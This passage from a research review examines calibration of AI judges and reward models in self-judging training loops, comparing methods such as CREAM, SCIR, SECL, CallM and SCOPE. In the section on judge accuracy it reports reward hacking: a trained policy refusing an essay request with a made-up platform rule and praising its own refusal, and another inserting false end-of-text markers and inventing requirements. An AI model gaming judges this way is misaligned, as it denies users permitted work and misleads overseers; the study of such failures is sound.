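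Both judges were underconfident throughout the run. The average reward from the trained output layer stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and the average from the token probabilities stayed 9 to 13 points below. The trained layer made the probabilities more accurate, but it is probably not the reason the calibration held, because the ordinary token probabilities didn't become overconfident during training either.

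The better-calibrated reward may not have produced a better policy. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the trained output layer and to 75.5% with token probabilities. The difference between the two methods is within the noise. Rewarding correct answers gave 76.9%.

The judge became overconfident when the researchers trained the policy only on the 1,758 problems it mostly failed. As mentioned earlier, its average probability was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. ECE was 0.11. Yet the share of wrong answers that it scored above 50% stayed at 9 to 10% throughout, so the policy was not learning to exploit it. The more likely cause is the base rate. Of the answers used to fit $a$ and $b$, 36% were right. If the judge scores right and wrong answers just as before but only 17% are right, the true odds at every score shrink by a factor of

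$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64}\approx0.36,$$

and a score of 50% comes true about 27% of the time. The same reasoning would explain the caution in the main run, where the policy was probably right much more often than 36% of the time.

These results come from one run per reward, and they concern correctness rather than preference. On RM-Bench, a test of preference pairs, the FuturixAI judge had a Brier score of 0.160 and an ordinary reward model had 0.079 (lower is better), after both were calibrated on the same 100 labels. The judge's advantage on mathematics therefore doesn't extend to preferences in general, and its calibration on preferences during training is untested.

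### Why the two experiments came out differently

The two set-ups differ in almost every respect.

| | GSM8K experiment | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.6B to 8B | 27B |
| Judge's AUROC on the policy's answers | 0.68 to 0.89, before training | 0.96, during training |
| Policy | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.7B |
| Policy's accuracy at the start | 33% and 61% | 72% |
| Steps | 150 to 250 | 100 |
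| Answers per step | 64 | 256 |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | none | 0.001 |
| Rewards divided by their spread | yes | no |

The judge's size relative to the policy is not enough to explain the difference. The 27B judge was about 15 times as large as its policy, but Wang's 7B Qwen judge was similarly large relative to its 0.5B policy, and its acceptance of wrong answers still nearly tripled. The shorter run is not a convincing explanation either. Across all of Wang's pairings, acceptance of wrong answers had typically risen well above its starting level by step 50. Wang's steps used fewer answers and a slightly higher learning rate, so step counts are only roughly comparable. The penalty was very small and may have had little effect.

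The judge's discrimination and the policy's accuracy are better candidates. A judge with an AUROC of 0.96 leaves fewer overrated errors for training to find. The policy's accuracy also limits how large the problem can become. Zhou writes the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are right as

$$\text{gap}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{FPR}-\text{accuracy}\times\text{FNR},$$

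where FPR is the share of wrong answers accepted and FNR the share of right answers rejected. The gap can never exceed the policy's error rate. At their starting accuracies, that is 67 points for the 0.5B policy on GSM8K and 28 points for the policy on competition mathematics.

The scaling of the rewards may also matter. Both experiments sampled eight answers per problem and compared each reward with the group's average, but only Wang also divided by the standard deviation. After this division, a group of wrong answers with scores of 0.70 and 0.72 pushes the policy as hard as a group with scores of 0 and 1. Without the division, the first group's push is 50 times weaker than the second's. In the competition run, 57% of groups were entirely right or entirely wrong, so leaving out the division could have prevented much training on meaningless differences. No experiment has varied these factors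 one at a time, so this is a guess about which of them matter.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test. Two studies suggest that this accuracy poorly predicts what happens during training, when the answers become less like those in the test.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the judges gave a score immediately, the policies eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent it.

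With judges that reasoned first, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 14B judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4B judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet it was the 4B judge whose policies did well. An 8B reasoning judge scored 86.0, but its policies failed. Unlike the 4B judge, it had not been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

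Most of the apparent success was not real. After 1,100 steps, a Llama 3.1 8B policy responded to a request for a short essay on good habits by refusing, inventing a platform rule against writing essays, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. It used this strategy in all 100 outputs that the researchers examined. gpt-oss-120b scored the refusal 9 out of 9. This judge's weights had not changed and it had not supplied the reward, but it was now scoring answers unlike any on which its judgment had seemed reliable. A calibration test that treated its scores as the truth would not have detected the failure.

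The same happened with judges that compared two answers, the case closest to preference judgments. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beat. The judge with reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 94.8% of test pairs, and the judge without reasoning agreed on 90.0%. The policy trained with the reasoning judge learned to insert false end-of-text markers and to make up extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, the judge on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, tended to treat these requirements as the user's.

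Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking in creative writing. They used a 32B judge trained on Reddit votes for stories as the standard. Among smaller judges, those that reasoned before answering were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but those that answered immediately trained policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One 4B reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

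The two studies may differ because the judges that did best in each were those most similar to the standard used to evaluate them. gpt-oss-120b reasons before it scores, and the successful judges had learned from its reasoning. The Reddit judge answers immediately, as did the judges that did best by its ratings. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility for their own result but did not test it. They also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the difference may not be due to reasoning. When a different model compared the resulting stories, it chose those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference.

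Both studies measure accuracy or agreement, so they don't show whether a judge with better-calibrated probabilities would have trained better policies. But they weaken the case for checking a judge once on a fixed test and trusting it for the rest of training.

### When the policy is its own judge

One pairing in Wang's experiment comes close to self-judging, because the 1.5B policy and the 1.5B judge both descend from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Acceptance of wrong answers rose from 56% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 61% to 43%. With a 0.6B judge from the newer Qwen3 family, which solved the problems about as well, acceptance rose from 55% to 99% and accuracy fell to 46.5%. Shared ancestry made little visible difference, but both acceptance rates ended so close to 100% that there was hardly any room for one.

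Zhou tested models as judges of their own answers. As mentioned earlier, a judge with the 4B model's original weights accepted far more of that model's wrong answers after training than before. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 44% to 93% with an 8B model and from 60% to 89% with a 14B model. The judge did not change, so the change in the answers was enough to produce a large rise. When training rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than one point.

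Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the new errors more often. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the 4B model's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% before and 57% afterwards. Wang found less transfer between judges. A Llama judge was little or no more likely to accept errors that had passed the 1.5B Qwen judge, but somewhat more likely to accept those that had passed the 3B and 7B Qwen judges.

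The outcome also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the self-judging loop five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed. The model's acceptance of its own answers rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Agnihotri and Kapoor have only one stable run for each reward, which is limited evidence that a judge will stay calibrated the next time.

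## Can a loop correct its confidence with its own signals alone?

A self-judging loop can get several verdicts on the same pair of responses. The model can judge the pair again with fresh sampling, an earlier checkpoint can judge it, and the DPO formula can rank it without a judging prompt. When two verdicts conflict, one of them is wrong, and the loop can detect the conflict without labels.

Suppose every pair has one right verdict. Two judges have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, they disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, and both are wrong on a share $m$. Every disagreement contains one error and every shared mistake contains two, so

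$$e_1+e_2=d+2m.$$

The loop can measure the disagreement rate $d$ on unlabelled pairs. If two versions of a judge disagree on 30% of pairs, their average error rate is at least 15%, so at least one is overconfident if both report 95% confidence throughout. The optimistic case for internal correction also assumes that the two judges err independently, so that $m=e_1e_2$. If they are equally accurate and better than chance, the disagreement rate alone then gives their error rate. For example, if they agree on 82% of pairs, each is right on 90%.

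Agreement often correlates with correctness, at least in reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a reward from the consistency of intermediate reasoning states across attempts at a problem. Whether agreement can also calibrate a judge depends on $m$, which the loop cannot measure.

### Comparing each model with the previous one

Self-rewarding has a poor record on small models. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran two rounds of it on Llama 2 7B and on Llama 3, after supervised training on about 3,400 human-annotated examples. Models this small are bad at following judging prompts, so the researchers scored answers with the DPO formula, using the starting model as the reference. Each model wrote five answers per prompt and was then trained on the usual hard-labelled pairs. Most of the prompts came from the training sets of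 five question-answering tests, which the researchers also used to measure the policy's accuracy.

In two rounds, Llama 2's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, fell from 60.44% to 46.55%. The average of a 13B version of Llama 2 over the five tests also fell, from 55.4% to 49.3%. Llama 3 barely changed, but its average fell by 2.6 points in the first round when the scores came from a judging prompt instead. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6% after one round of self-rewarding, but was back at 10.7% after three.

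CREAM keeps the loop but softens its labels, by an amount that the loop measures itself. The current model ranks the five answers to a prompt, the model from the previous round ranks the same five, and Kendall's $\tau$ compares the two rankings. The consistency rate is

$$C=\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\tau+1}{2}\right),$$

averaged over all prompts. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight of them, $\tau$ is 0.6 and that prompt contributes 0.8, so without ties $C$ is simply the share of pairs that both models put in the same order.

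The loss gives the usual label a weight of $C$ and the reversed label a weight of $1-C$. With $\Delta$ as the winner's score minus the loser's,

$$L=-C\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta}=\sigma(\Delta)-C.$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(\Delta)=C$, so the best-fitting preference probability is $C$. $C$ is therefore a soft label, and unlike the clamped labels in Constitutional AI, it changes with the judge's stability.

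A single value of $C$ covers the whole dataset, so pairs on which the two models agree get the same label as pairs on which they disagree. If a judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, in equal numbers, even a perfectly chosen $C$ of 0.75 is 20 points off on every pair. Wang and colleagues tried a separate $C$ for each prompt, which did slightly worse (82.2% against 83.4% on Llama 3). They attribute this to variance, which seems right given that each prompt has only ten pairs to count.

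The table shows accuracy after two rounds. The averages cover all five tests.

| Training | Llama 2, ARC-Easy | Llama 2, average | Llama 3, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised stage | 60.44% | 49.35% | 80.24% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 46.55% | 40.08% | 80.71% |
| Soft label with a hand-set constant | 60.06% | 49.95% | 81.29% |
| CREAM | 62.08% | 50.51% | 83.37% |
| External reward model | 71.72% | 59.35% | 82.12% |

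CREAM prevented the collapse of Llama 2, but nearly all of the benefit came from softening the labels rather than from measuring consistency. Replacing the measured consistency $C$ with a constant found by search still recovered 9.9 of the 10.4 points. The measured $C$ mattered more on Llama 3, where the constant achieved only about a fifth of CREAM's gain over plain self-rewarding.

The external reward model was InternLM2, and Wang and colleagues improved its scores with the correct answers to the training questions. On Llama 2, the model trained with these rewards finished almost 9 points above CREAM, which shows how much room CREAM left for improvement. On Llama 3, CREAM finished slightly ahead, although the externally rewarded model had scored 83.09% one round earlier. The researchers also tried computing $C$ with the external model instead of the previous checkpoint. This worked better,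 especially for Llama 2, so a weak model's previous checkpoint is a poor substitute for an external reward model.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong

The last two Llama 3 models trained with CREAM ranked pairs in the same order 92% of the time. With plain self-rewarding, they agreed only 46% of the time, slightly less than chance. But CREAM's rankings matched known labels at most about 70% of the time.

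These figures imply that the two models share most of their mistakes. If each is right on 70% of pairs, their error rates add up to 60 points. Exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so disagreement accounts for only 8 of those points. The other 52 are shared mistakes counted twice, so both models are wrong on 26% of pairs. If their errors were independent, 92% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 96%. The calculation is rough because the agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of pairs, but the gap between 96% and 70% is far too large for that to explain. As a training label, 0.92 is overconfident by about 20 points, though still better than a label of 1.

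High agreement is also easy to get because the models being compared are only one round of training apart. If that round changed nothing, $C$ would be 1 and CREAM would reduce to ordinary hard-label training. Lowering the learning rate can therefore make the labels more confident without making any judgment more accurate.

At the other extreme, $C$ can reverse the labels. It averaged only 0.39 in CREAM's first round, when there is no earlier model with a DPO score and the comparison uses raw likelihoods under the starting model. By the derivation above, the best-fitting probability for the favoured answer was then 39%, so the loss pushed the model slightly towards the answers it had ranked last. CREAM's theory excludes this case because it gives the usual label a weight of $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$, where $\lambda\ge0$ is the strength of a pull towards 50%, and this weight never falls below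 one half. Wang and colleagues regard 0.39 as acceptable because the labels are far from completely reversed. Llama 3 still improved by 1.5 points in that round, which is hard to attribute to the accuracy of its own rankings.

### Comparing two readings of the same model

The two opinions can also come from a single checkpoint. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares the verdict Mistral-7B gives under a judging prompt with the one implied by the DPO formula. During plain self-rewarding, the two verdicts differed on 48 to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. This disagreement is a useful warning that needs no labels, because one verdict must be wrong whenever the two differ, so their average error rate was at least 24%.

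The paper's remedy, called SCIR, trains the policy on a pair only when both readings choose the same winner. There is good reason to filter this way. If each reading is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the verdicts they share are right

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 84\%$$

of the time. On RewardBench, shared verdicts were indeed more accurate than those of either reading alone.

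SCIR also adds a loss that pulls the two readings together, and this part is bad for calibration. Let $q$ be the probability for A from the reading in training, and $p$ the probability from the other reading, which stays fixed for that step. Whenever the fixed reading is more than 70% sure of a verdict, the loss is the divergence of $q$ from $p$ plus the entropy of $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

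The entropy term is meant to stop both readings from settling at 50%, but it exactly cancels the part of the divergence that would have kept $q$ near $p$. The remaining expression is linear in $q$, and if $p$ is above one half, its minimum is at $q=1$. A reading of 75% therefore drives the other reading towards 100%, and the same happens in the opposite direction. If the readings initially conflict, the more confident one has the stronger effect. They end up agreeing with near certainty, whether or not the verdict is right.

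Training the readings to agree also makes their agreement useless as evidence that a verdict is correct. Once they agree on almost every pair, the verdicts they share are no more accurate than either reading's verdicts overall.

SCIR still raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds. A loop with labels from the external reward model Skywork-Reward-8B reached only 15.9%. This is a strong result for internal signals, but SCIR also penalised length and refreshed its labels at every training step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those signals. Leaving out the agreement loss in the last round lowered the win rate by only 2.2 points. The experiments measure accuracy and agreement, so they don't show how overconfident the two readings became.

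### The gap between answering and checking

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) measure calibration in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, though for answers to questions and not for preferences. A model that states its confidence while answering tends to overstate it. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when it then checks that answer, is often better calibrated, so their method, SECL, trains the stated confidence to match it.

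The model first answers a question and picks a confidence level from 0 to 9. A frozen copy of the original model then computes P(True) for this answer and for several alternatives, usually the other options of a multiple-choice question. Models tend to say "True" to whatever they are shown, so SECL uses a relative figure:

$$\frac{e^{P(a)/T}}{e^{P(a)/T}+\sum_k e^{P(d_k)/T}},$$

where $P(a)$ is P(True) for the model's answer, $P(d_k)$ is P(True) for alternative $k$, and $T$ is a temperature. If the result differs from the stated confidence by more than one level, SECL trains a small set of added weights towards a target that lies at most 7.5 points from the current confidence. It does so only when the entropy of the model's output suggests that the kind of question has changed, so it trained on just 6 to 26% of a stream of 2,000 questions.

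The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a model whose confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.292 → 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.258 → 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.314 → 0.254 | 0.250 |
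| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.275 → 0.251 | 0.222 |

SECL reduced ECE by 56 to 78%, a large improvement for a method whose updates use no labels. But it did only slightly better than the constant baseline on the two Llama models and worse on the other two, so it mostly corrected the general level of confidence. On three of the four models, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reading the relative P(True) from the frozen model gave a higher AUROC than SECL on all four models and a better Brier score on three.

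Labels also seem to have helped set the method's temperature. It ranges from 0.7 to 3.0, and each model's value is the one with the lowest ECE among the five reported. Computing ECE requires an answer key. The choice of temperature matters a lot. At $T=3.0$, the training signal for Llama 3.2 3B would have had an ECE of 0.247, worse than the stated confidence it was supposed to correct.

The researchers also chose these four models because all of them had a gap between stated confidence and P(True). They found no such gap in Qwen2.5 3B, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.247, relative P(True) had an ECE of at least 0.257 at every temperature, and SECL brought no improvement. Determining whether a model has this gap requires labels, which the loop does not have.

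Training a model towards the wrong signal can make its calibration much worse. When Hedna and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B towards self-consistency, which measures how far ten sampled answers agree, its ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432. Yet self-consistency had an ECE of only 0.093 when they used it directly as a confidence score. A signal can therefore be better calibrated than the model's confidence and still worsen that confidence when used for training. P(True) also failed in one longer test, a stream of 4,000 questions on which Phi's ECE was 0.259 with SECL and 0.192 without it.

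Preference judgments probably don't offer a similar gap. Writing an answer and checking it are different tasks, but a verdict that A beats B is already a check, and asking whether that verdict is correct mostly repeats the question. The nearest equivalent is the difference between the judging prompt and the DPO formula, and the judging prompt may be the weaker of the two. In the SCIR experiments, Mistral-7B under plain self-rewarding judged only about 50% of RewardBench pairs correctly when prompted, and the DPO formula did better.

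### A frozen copy as the second opinion

SECL takes its signal from a frozen copy so that training can't corrupt the signal. *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with images. The policy samples several solutions to a problem, and each solution's initial reward $r$ is the share of solutions that reach the same answer. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each solution from 0 to 1. The loop multiplies $r$ by a factor that rises smoothly with this score, from about $1-\lambda_-$ to about $1+\lambda_+$.

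These bounds determine when the frozen judge can override the majority. Suppose six of ten solutions give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. The right solutions earn more only if their factor is over twice as large. With both $\lambda$s at 0.3, the factors range from 0.7 to 1.3, a ratio of at most 1.86, so the wrong answer keeps the higher reward however badly it scores. If the split is five to four, a ratio above 1.25 is enough, and the judge can reverse the order. The judge can therefore correct only narrow majorities, but the policy is most overconfident when a broad majority gives a wrong answer.

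Wu and colleagues bounded the factor because using the judge's raw score as the reward often made training unstable and pulled the policy towards the judge's preferences. That fits Zhou's finding that judges with their original weights accepted more wrong answers as the policy changed.

The gains in accuracy are the best evidence for internal correction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 25.0% to 30.9% on the MathVision test after training on geometry problems without their answers. Majority voting reached 27.5%, and training on the true answers reached 29.1%. Averaged over five tests, the method matched training on the true answers when both used the geometry problems, and fell short by 0.5 and 0.7 points when both used two other problem sets.

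Neither signal alone helped nearly as much as the combination. On two of the tests, agreement shares without the judge added 0.2 points on average, the judge's scores without the shares added about 1.6, and the two together added 4.3. The small Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 12.8% to 9.6% on MathVision with majority voting, but rose to 16.3% with the frozen judge. So an internal judge can make a policy more accurate, but these experiments did not test whether the policy's confidence matched its improved accuracy.

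### Errors that every version shares

Each of these signals exposes a different kind of mistake. In the following made-up example, a judge gets 300 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, and each wrong verdict has a single cause.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Number | Signal that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in sampling the verdict | 50 | Repeated samples |
| Instability from the latest round of training | 40 | The previous model's ranking |
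| Gradual drift over many rounds | 30 | A frozen copy of the starting model |
| A fault in the judging prompt alone | 60 | The DPO formula |
| A taste for long answers in every version and every reading | 120 | None |

Even if the loop found and corrected every mistake in the first four rows, the 120 wrong verdicts in the last row would remain. All the signals would then agree on all 1,000 comparisons, but the judge would be right on only 88% of them. The signals would agree just as completely if the last row held 400 mistakes. Agreement among pooled policies that began as copies of one model also doesn't show how many mistakes they share.

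No method that uses only the model's own outputs can tell whether its confidence matches readers' verdicts. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and one group of readers agrees with it on 70% of pairs while another agrees on 30%. The model's samples, checkpoints and token probabilities are identical in both cases, so any calculation based on them must give the same confidence. A confidence of 70% is right for the first group but 40 points too high for the second. A confidence of 50% is 20 points off for both, and any other value is further off for one of them. Only verdicts from the readers themselves can show which group the judge is serving.

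## Which external checks restore calibration, and how much do they need?

In a self-judging loop, outside verdicts can correct the judge's probabilities after it compares two answers, train the judge, or replace the judge as the source of reward. Correcting the probabilities is the easiest option to add, but the correction goes out of date when the judge or the policy changes.

### Correcting the probabilities group by group

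The simplest correction fits one or two constants, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did with 1,024 labelled answers. It adjusts all verdicts with the same confidence in the same way, so it misses errors that cancel out between groups. For example, a judge that always reports 80% confidence might be right 70% of the time when it picks the longer answer and 90% of the time when it picks the shorter one.

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of comparisons at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each known bias of a judge as a calibration error in some group $g$:

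$$\text{bias}_g=\max_I\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f\mid g,\ f\in I\,]\,\bigr|.$$

Here $f$ is the judge's probability for the first answer, $Y$ is 1 if a person preferred that answer and 0 otherwise, and $I$ runs over intervals of confidence. Self-preference shows up as overconfidence in answers from the judge's own model family.

The paper's method, CallM, leaves the judge unchanged. The judge compares each pair of answers once and gives a confidence level. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the software compresses the difference between the two lists. A fitting algorithm then uses these differences and the confidence levels to find groups of pairs where the judge's confidence departs from people's verdicts, and adjusts the confidence for those groups. Engineers don't have to name the groups, but they can add facts such as which answer is longer.

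Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change which answer the judge prefers. Suppose a judge gives longer answers a 60% chance of being preferred, but readers prefer them only 40% of the time. The correction lowers the judge's estimate to 40%, which reverses its verdict and raises accuracy on those pairs from 40% to 60%. In general, reversing a verdict raises accuracy by $|2f^*-1|$, where $f^*$ is the corrected probability, minus an allowance for any remaining calibration error.

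The tests used Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge on five preference datasets, which ranged from 709 to 73,900 comparisons. CallM cut the error in the worst group by a median of 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, CallM also beat methods that fit one overall correction to the same labels.

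The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest, although some of the 13.4% is sampling noise that even a perfectly calibrated judge would show. Specifying the known biases for the algorithm lowered the position error from 5.4% to 3.7% on a set of 10,200 comparisons, but only from 13.4% to 12.5% on the smallest set.

Correcting for model family would do little in a self-judging loop, because the same model writes and judges both answers in every pair. All the pairs belong to one group, so the algorithm has to find its groups in the answers themselves. CallM's bound on a group's bias is looser for rarer groups, so it protects least against a trick the policy has only just begun to use. By the time the trick is common, the labels are too old to contain many examples of it.

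### Leaving out doubtful verdicts

A loop can also discard the verdicts it has least reason to trust. SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold that limits the error rate among the verdicts it accepts. It averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, then picks the loosest threshold at which a set of labelled comparisons satisfies

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}}(E_i-\alpha)\le -1,$$

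where $E_i$ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and $\alpha$ is the target error rate. At $\alpha=0.10$, each right verdict lowers the sum by 0.1 and each wrong one raises it by 0.9, so a threshold that lets in $k$ errors must accept at least $10(k+1)$ verdicts. If it accepts 500, it can let in 49 errors, or 9.8%. The $-1$ leaves room for the next comparison, which has no label.

Badshah and colleagues set the threshold on 1,000 labelled comparisons from each benchmark, tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Accepting all verdicts with a reported confidence of at least 90% gave error rates of 18% to 25% on MT-Bench.

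SCOPE discards some of a judge's verdicts to meet its target. At the 10% target, it kept 98% of a 32B judge's verdicts on RewardBench but only 25% of a 7B judge's verdicts on MT-Bench. At a 5% target, it kept 1.8% of the 7B judge's verdicts on MT-Bench.

The guarantee covers the average error of the accepted verdicts, not the confidence of each one. DPO training on them with hard labels still pushes every implied probability towards 100%. A soft label of 0.9 would be about right on average, but too low for the easy pairs and too high for the hard ones.

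SCOPE's guarantee also assumes that the labelled and new comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. Training breaks this assumption because the policy learns to write more of the answers that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge is wrong on 50% of the accepted pairs that contain such an answer and on 5% of the rest. If pairs with such an answer grow from 10% to 50% of all accepted pairs, the error rate rises from 9.5% to 27.5%. Badshah and colleagues list shifts in the data and strategic behaviour by models among the threats to the guarantee.

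Labelling a new random sample of the policy's current answers makes the assumption hold again, but only until the next update to the policy or the judge.

### Making a few human labels go further

When human labels are scarce, verdicts from other models can supplement them. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks competing models using a few human comparisons and many comparisons by 21 language-model judges. It first fits Bradley-Terry scores for each judge, with a separate term for the judge's position bias. It then extracts the ranking the judges share from these scores and uses the human votes to estimate how closely people follow that ranking.

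This saves labels because it leaves less to estimate. Ranking $N$ models from human votes alone means fitting $N-1$ scores, while scaling the judges' common ranking takes one number. With $n$ human comparisons, the expected excess loss is about

$$\frac{N-1}{2n}\quad\text{from human votes alone, and}\quad\frac{1}{2n}+\Delta\quad\text{with the common ranking},$$

where $\Delta$ is the error that remains if people's tastes don't follow that ranking. For 20 models and 800 votes, the first figure is 0.012 and the second is 0.0006 plus $\Delta$. More human votes shrink the first figure but not $\Delta$, so DIAL gives the judges less weight when the human votes contradict them.

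On Chatbot Arena, which had 20 models, human votes alone gave usable scores in every random split only with at least 800 comparisons. DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human votes with fewer comparisons. A self-judging loop could use DIAL to test whether its latest checkpoint is better than the previous one. This would not show whether verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, because DIAL estimates the quality of whole models.

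### When an old correction makes things worse

It's tempting to fit a correction once and reuse it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go when judges grade answers as right or wrong. If a judge accepts a share $q_1$ of right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of wrong ones, we can recover a model's true accuracy $\theta$ from the share $p$ of its answers that the judge accepts:

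$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{J},\qquad J=q_1+q_0-1.$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Applying the same correction to two models divides the raw gap between them by $J$.

On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen before correction and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. A second judge also reversed the order, placing Gemma 21.8 points behind. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, so the correction widened a gap that was already in the wrong direction.

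Successive checkpoints in a training loop are also different models. In Wang's experiment, a 7B judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 22% to 54% while the policy's accuracy stayed at 61%. If the judge still accepted 80% of right answers, total acceptance would rise from 57% to 70%, and a correction fitted before training would put accuracy at about 83% when it was still 61%.

Comparing $J$ between versions can reveal the problem, but it can also miss it. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in $J$ between Qwen and Gemma, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 9 and 6 points when Gemma was actually ahead by 0.3 points.

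A safer estimator, PPI++, starts from the human labels for the model in question and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}}-\hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

$\bar Y$ is the accuracy on the labelled answers, the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's acceptance rates, and $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, still far from 4.8. PPI++ needs separate labels for each model, so a loop would need new ones for every checkpoint being measured.

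### Rewarding honest probabilities

Outside labels can also train the judge to report better probabilities in the first place. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts would push its reported confidence from 70% towards 100%, but a proper scoring rule removes this incentive. The table shows the Brier penalty for a verdict that is right 70% of the time.

| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
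|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For a reported confidence $c$, the average penalty is $0.21+(c-0.7)^2$, which is lowest at the true 70%. Raising the reported confidence from 70% to 100% lowers the penalty by 0.09 when the verdict is right but increases it by 0.51 when the verdict is wrong.

Damani and colleagues use this idea in RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question and states its confidence. According to *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), RLCR adds a Brier term to the usual reward for a correct answer, and the same construction works with any bounded proper scoring rule.

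A short calculation shows why the rule should be bounded. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. A model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right then expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

so better answers always earn more. With the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right expects $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. The model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns exactly zero.

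RLCR targets questions with known answers. In a preference version, a person's vote would replace the known answer, and the judge would score best by reporting the share of people who agree with its verdict. The votes have to come from outside the training loop, because if the judge's own majority vote decides whether a verdict is right, the same scoring rule trains the judge to predict its own consistency.

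### Learning to predict another judge

Zhang, Shan and colleagues adapted this approach to open-ended answers, using GPT-5.4 as the outside judge. A model writes an answer and then predicts the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 will give it for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward is

$$0.7\times\text{quality}+0.3\times\left(1-\frac{\text{average error}}{9}\right)^2,$$

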